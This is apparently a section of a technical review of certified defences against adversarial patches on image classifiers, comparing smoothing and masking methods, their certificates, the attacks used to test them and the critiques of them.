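
### Images that may already carry a patch

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that already contains a patch. With smoothing, the same check works in both cases. If the received image passes the margin test, the untouched original gets the same label, because it differs from the received image only inside one square and the theorem covers every such image.

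The converse does not hold. An attacked version of a certified image keeps its label but can lose its certificate. A patch can cut the lead by 2Δ, and the attacked image must still have a lead of 2Δ to pass the test itself. The original image x therefore needs

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 4Δ + [c > c′]

to guarantee that every attacked version also passes. This is the same lead that a certificate against two patches requires. With strips of width 4 and 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it is 32 votes out of 32. At that setting, an attacker can't produce a certified change of label, but can probably strip the certificate from most images. An operator who acts only on certified answers must plan for that.

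*MRCert* calls an image "round-trip certified" if the image and all its patched versions have certificates. The term and the idea of certifying received images come from work on image segmentation by Yatsura and colleagues. *MRCert* compares smoothing with masking defences, which hide part of the image and classify the rest. The masks are large and numerous enough that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

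The usual masking test certifies an image if every copy with one or two masks gets the same label as the unmasked image. If a clean image passes this test and a patch then changes its unmasked label, the patched image always fails the test, because the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the old label. A masking defence can still return the right answer for the patched image, but cannot certify it.

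MRCert, the paper's own method, handles the two situations separately:

1. If every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked image, the method treats the image as clean and returns that label. It issues a certificate if every copy with three masks agrees as well.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose answer stays the same whichever two further masks it adds, and returns that answer. It issues a certificate if some mask's answer survives any three further masks.

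Images that fit neither case get a best-effort label without a certificate. A clean image is round-trip certified if every copy of it with four masks gets the same label as the image.

To test this, the researchers attacked 500 randomly chosen images with 16-pixel patches. On ImageNet, the masking defence PatchCURE labelled 67.6% of the patched images correctly but certified only 12.8%, and it certified none of the images that the undefended network got wrong. MRCert labelled 62.4% correctly and certified 44.2%, including 35.1% of the images that the undefended network got wrong. With 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE certified none of the images and MRCert certified 24.8%.

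That test left out smoothing, but the paper gives round-trip figures for VOT, a smoothing classifier taken from CrossCert. On clean ImageNet images, VOT certified 50.9% against 16-pixel patches and round-trip certified 30.5%. Against 32-pixel patches, it certified 41.2% and round-trip certified 12.1%. MRCert's round-trip figures on ImageNet were higher, at 38.7% for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, the two methods were nearly level, at 28.6% for VOT and 28.2% for MRCert.

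The 4Δ condition explains why VOT's figure falls so fast. If VOT uses strips 19 pixels wide, as other ImageNet tests do, the required lead is 136 of 224 votes for 16-pixel patches and 200 for 32-pixel patches. For 48-pixel patches it would be 264, more than the 224 votes available. This fits the paper's report that VOT certified no 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

### Certified wrong answers

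Certified accuracy leaves out wrong answers that hold certificates, so an operator can't tell from it alone how often a certified answer is right. That rate is certified accuracy divided by the share of all images that hold a certificate, and papers seldom report that share.

The published accuracies give a lower limit on the share of certified answers that are correct. Levine and Feizi's column classifier labelled 83.82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 57.58% of the images were both correctly labelled and certified. In the worst case, the 16.18% it mislabelled are all certified too, so 57.58 of every 73.76 certified answers are right, or 78%. The same calculation gives only 20% for their ImageNet classifier. The true shares are probably much higher, because wrong votes tend to be scattered across classes, but a defender should measure them on validation images.

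An attacker who stays within the size limit can't turn a right answer into a certified wrong one, but can get a certificate for an answer that was already wrong. Suppose that on a picture of a ship, "truck" has 14 votes, "ship" has 10 and 8 strips abstain. A 5 × 5 patch touches eight strips, of which six voted for "ship" and two abstained. If all eight now vote for "truck", it leads by 22 to 4, and the image passes the test. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the original image was also labelled "truck". *MRCert* identifies this as a danger of smoothing's lower clean accuracy, since every mislabelled image gives the attacker a chance to do this.

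In a 2025 technical report, Zhou, Wei and colleagues describe the same problem for defences that detect patches and raise a warning. In their example, a classifier mistakes a cliff sign for a no-limit sign and issues a warning. An attacker then adds a patch that removes the warning but leaves the wrong label in place. Their detector, HiCert, also certifies images that the network mislabels. It warns if any masked copy of the image gets a different label or a low-confidence prediction.

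### Attacks on the classifier

Attacking certified images is useful even when the proof is correct, because it can expose errors in the code. If any attack within the stated limits changes the predicted label of a certified image, the implementation is wrong.

Levine and Feizi attacked their column classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with strips of width 4 and θ = 0.3. Each vote is either 0 or 1, so the vote total has no useful gradient. They instead attacked a substitute that averages the softmax scores of all 32 strips, adjusting the patch's pixels step by step to lower the average score of the right class. For each image, they tried 80 random patch positions with 150 steps each. After every step, they checked the real vote and kept a patch only if the classifier's prediction was wrong.

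The certified lower bound held, as it should, and the column classifier was much more robust than an undefended ResNet-18. The attack was thorough but not exhaustive. Its 80 random tries covered nearly all of the 28 horizontal patch positions but left most of the 784 positions overall untested.

Levine and Feizi also tried an attack that the certificate doesn't cover, in which the attacker changes every pixel by a small amount. Every strip then contains altered pixels, so all 32 votes could change and no margin is large enough to guarantee the prediction. The attack took 50 steps of 0.5/255 each. The column classifier was less accurate under it than the undefended network, though they describe the difference as not dramatic.

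The certificate also does not cover rotating or shifting the whole image, which alters every strip, or tampering with the training data. Rain and glare can alter more strips than the certificate allows.

### The argument that certificates are not security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They write mainly about certificates for small changes to every pixel, but their points apply to certificates in general.

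A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, but the current label may be wrong. An attacked image can also have a certificate, so having one doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. For example, a classifier that returns the same class for every input certifies all of them. Levine and Feizi's failed MNIST classifiers seem to have done this.

This is correct, but its consequences depend on whether the attacker keeps the patch within the size limit. If so, a certified label is the one the untouched image would have received, and the operator doesn't need to know whether there was a patch. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker known to be within the certified limit, but conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliably informative. That goes too far for patches, because a certificate rules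 out a successful attack by any patch up to the stated size. The constant classifier is less of a worry because its certified accuracy would immediately reveal the problem.

Their second argument is that an operator who hears "guaranteed" may drop other safeguards, even though the guarantee covers only one kind of attack. They say that certificates may then amount to "security theater". Levine and Feizi similarly warned in 2020 that provable guarantees could make users overconfident and that robustness does not guarantee correctness. The counts in the table above show how easily patch certificates can cause overconfidence, since a reader who sees "5 × 5" may not expect a patch of nine pixels to defeat the certificate.

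Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can and cannot be, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. The patch guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, because it assumes an attacker who knows the network and can compute every vote. But real attackers may know less, and an image without a certificate is an obvious one to attack first. Showing certificates only to the operator removes this hint and has little downside.

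The strongest part of the critique is that no proof can establish the limit on patch size. A 5-pixel certificate does not cover a 6-pixel patch, as the example with 16 votes to 15 shows. A defender has to justify the limit on practical grounds, for instance that a larger sticker would be noticed or would cover the sign.

### Reading the numbers

A patch size in pixels means little without the image size. Levine and Feizi report 13.9% certified and 44.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet for a 42 × 42 patch, but their results table doesn't give the image size. The patch covers 2.0% of a 299 × 299 image and 3.5% of a 224 × 224 one. The 2.0% figure is probably right, because the patch size comes from an attack on 299-pixel images. Xiang and colleagues' result of 14.0% for patches covering 2% of the pixels is also consistent with that figure.

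The size of the test set also matters. Each certificate is exact, but certified accuracy on a sample only estimates the classifier's performance on new images. Levine and Feizi's 13.9% is 139 images out of 1,000, so the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. For a result near 41% on all 50,000 validation images, the margin is about 0.4 points.

The table compares the original ImageNet result with later ones for patches covering about 2% of the image.

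| Defence | Method | Image side | Patch side | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi (2020) | Columns of width 25, ResNet-50 | 299 | 42 | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| Position-aware count, from *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) | Columns of width 19, ViT-B | 224 | 32 | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| VOT, from *MRCert* (2026) | Smoothing, vision transformer | 224 | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% |
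| PatchCURE, from *MRCert* (2026) | Masking, vision transformer | 224 | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, from *MRCert* (2026) | Masking that can certify patched images | 224 | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Certified accuracy for smoothing has roughly tripled since 2020, nearly all of it because of better networks and training, while the certificate has hardly changed. Masking is 10 points ahead of smoothing in clean accuracy, and PatchCURE is also 12 points ahead in certified accuracy. MRCert accepts lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE, slightly below that of smoothing, in exchange for certificates on patched images.

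Results on CIFAR-10 are harder to compare, because many newer defences enlarge its images from 32 to 224 pixels. In *MRCert*, VOT certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 32-pixel patches. Such a patch is about 4.6 pixels wide at the original scale, so the result isn't directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's 57.58% for 5 × 5 patches.

It also matters whether the image is enlarged before or after the hidden columns are blanked out. Bicubic interpolation, a common way to enlarge images, computes each new pixel from a 4 × 4 group of original ones. If the attacker changes a 5 × 5 square before the enlargement, the altered region can be 55 pixels wide afterwards instead of 35, so a certificate for 35-pixel patches on the enlarged image doesn't cover it. Salman and colleagues avoid this problem by blanking out the hidden columns before enlarging.

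Some figures that look like certified accuracies lack a complete proof. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the pixels, against 62.1% for PatchCleanser, an established masking defence. The method places masks so that exactly six of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the predictions on the masked copies of the image disagree, it returns the class predicted exactly six times.

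The theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but that coverage doesn't make this voting rule safe. Suppose every masked copy of a clean image is labeled "ship". After an attack, the six copies that hide the patch are still labeled "ship", but the attacker can influence all the others. If exactly six of those switch to "airplane" and the rest stay "ship", the rule returns "airplane". Without a proof that the network can't behave this way, the 75.5% isn't a certified accuracy in the sense used here.

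*Filtered-ViT* reports 53.2% "robust accuracy" against a single patch covering 1% of the image, and this figure has a similar gap. The method filters the image before making the ablations, so a patch can alter pixels outside its own square. The filter's largest window is 7 × 7 pixels, which would only widen the patch by 3 pixels on each side. But the filter can also weight pixels by an attention map. If a network computes that map from the whole image, a patch can influence the filtering everywhere, and Δ no longer limits the number of votes a patch can change.

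Two other kinds of result are also called certified but guarantee less. CostCert's figures for k above 1 certify only that the correct label stays among the top k labels. Detection methods such as HiCert certify an image if every harmful patch on it would trigger a warning. They don't guarantee a correct label, so after a warning a person or another system must decide what the image shows. Zhou and colleagues bring this kind of certified accuracy to within 0.1 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the pixels.
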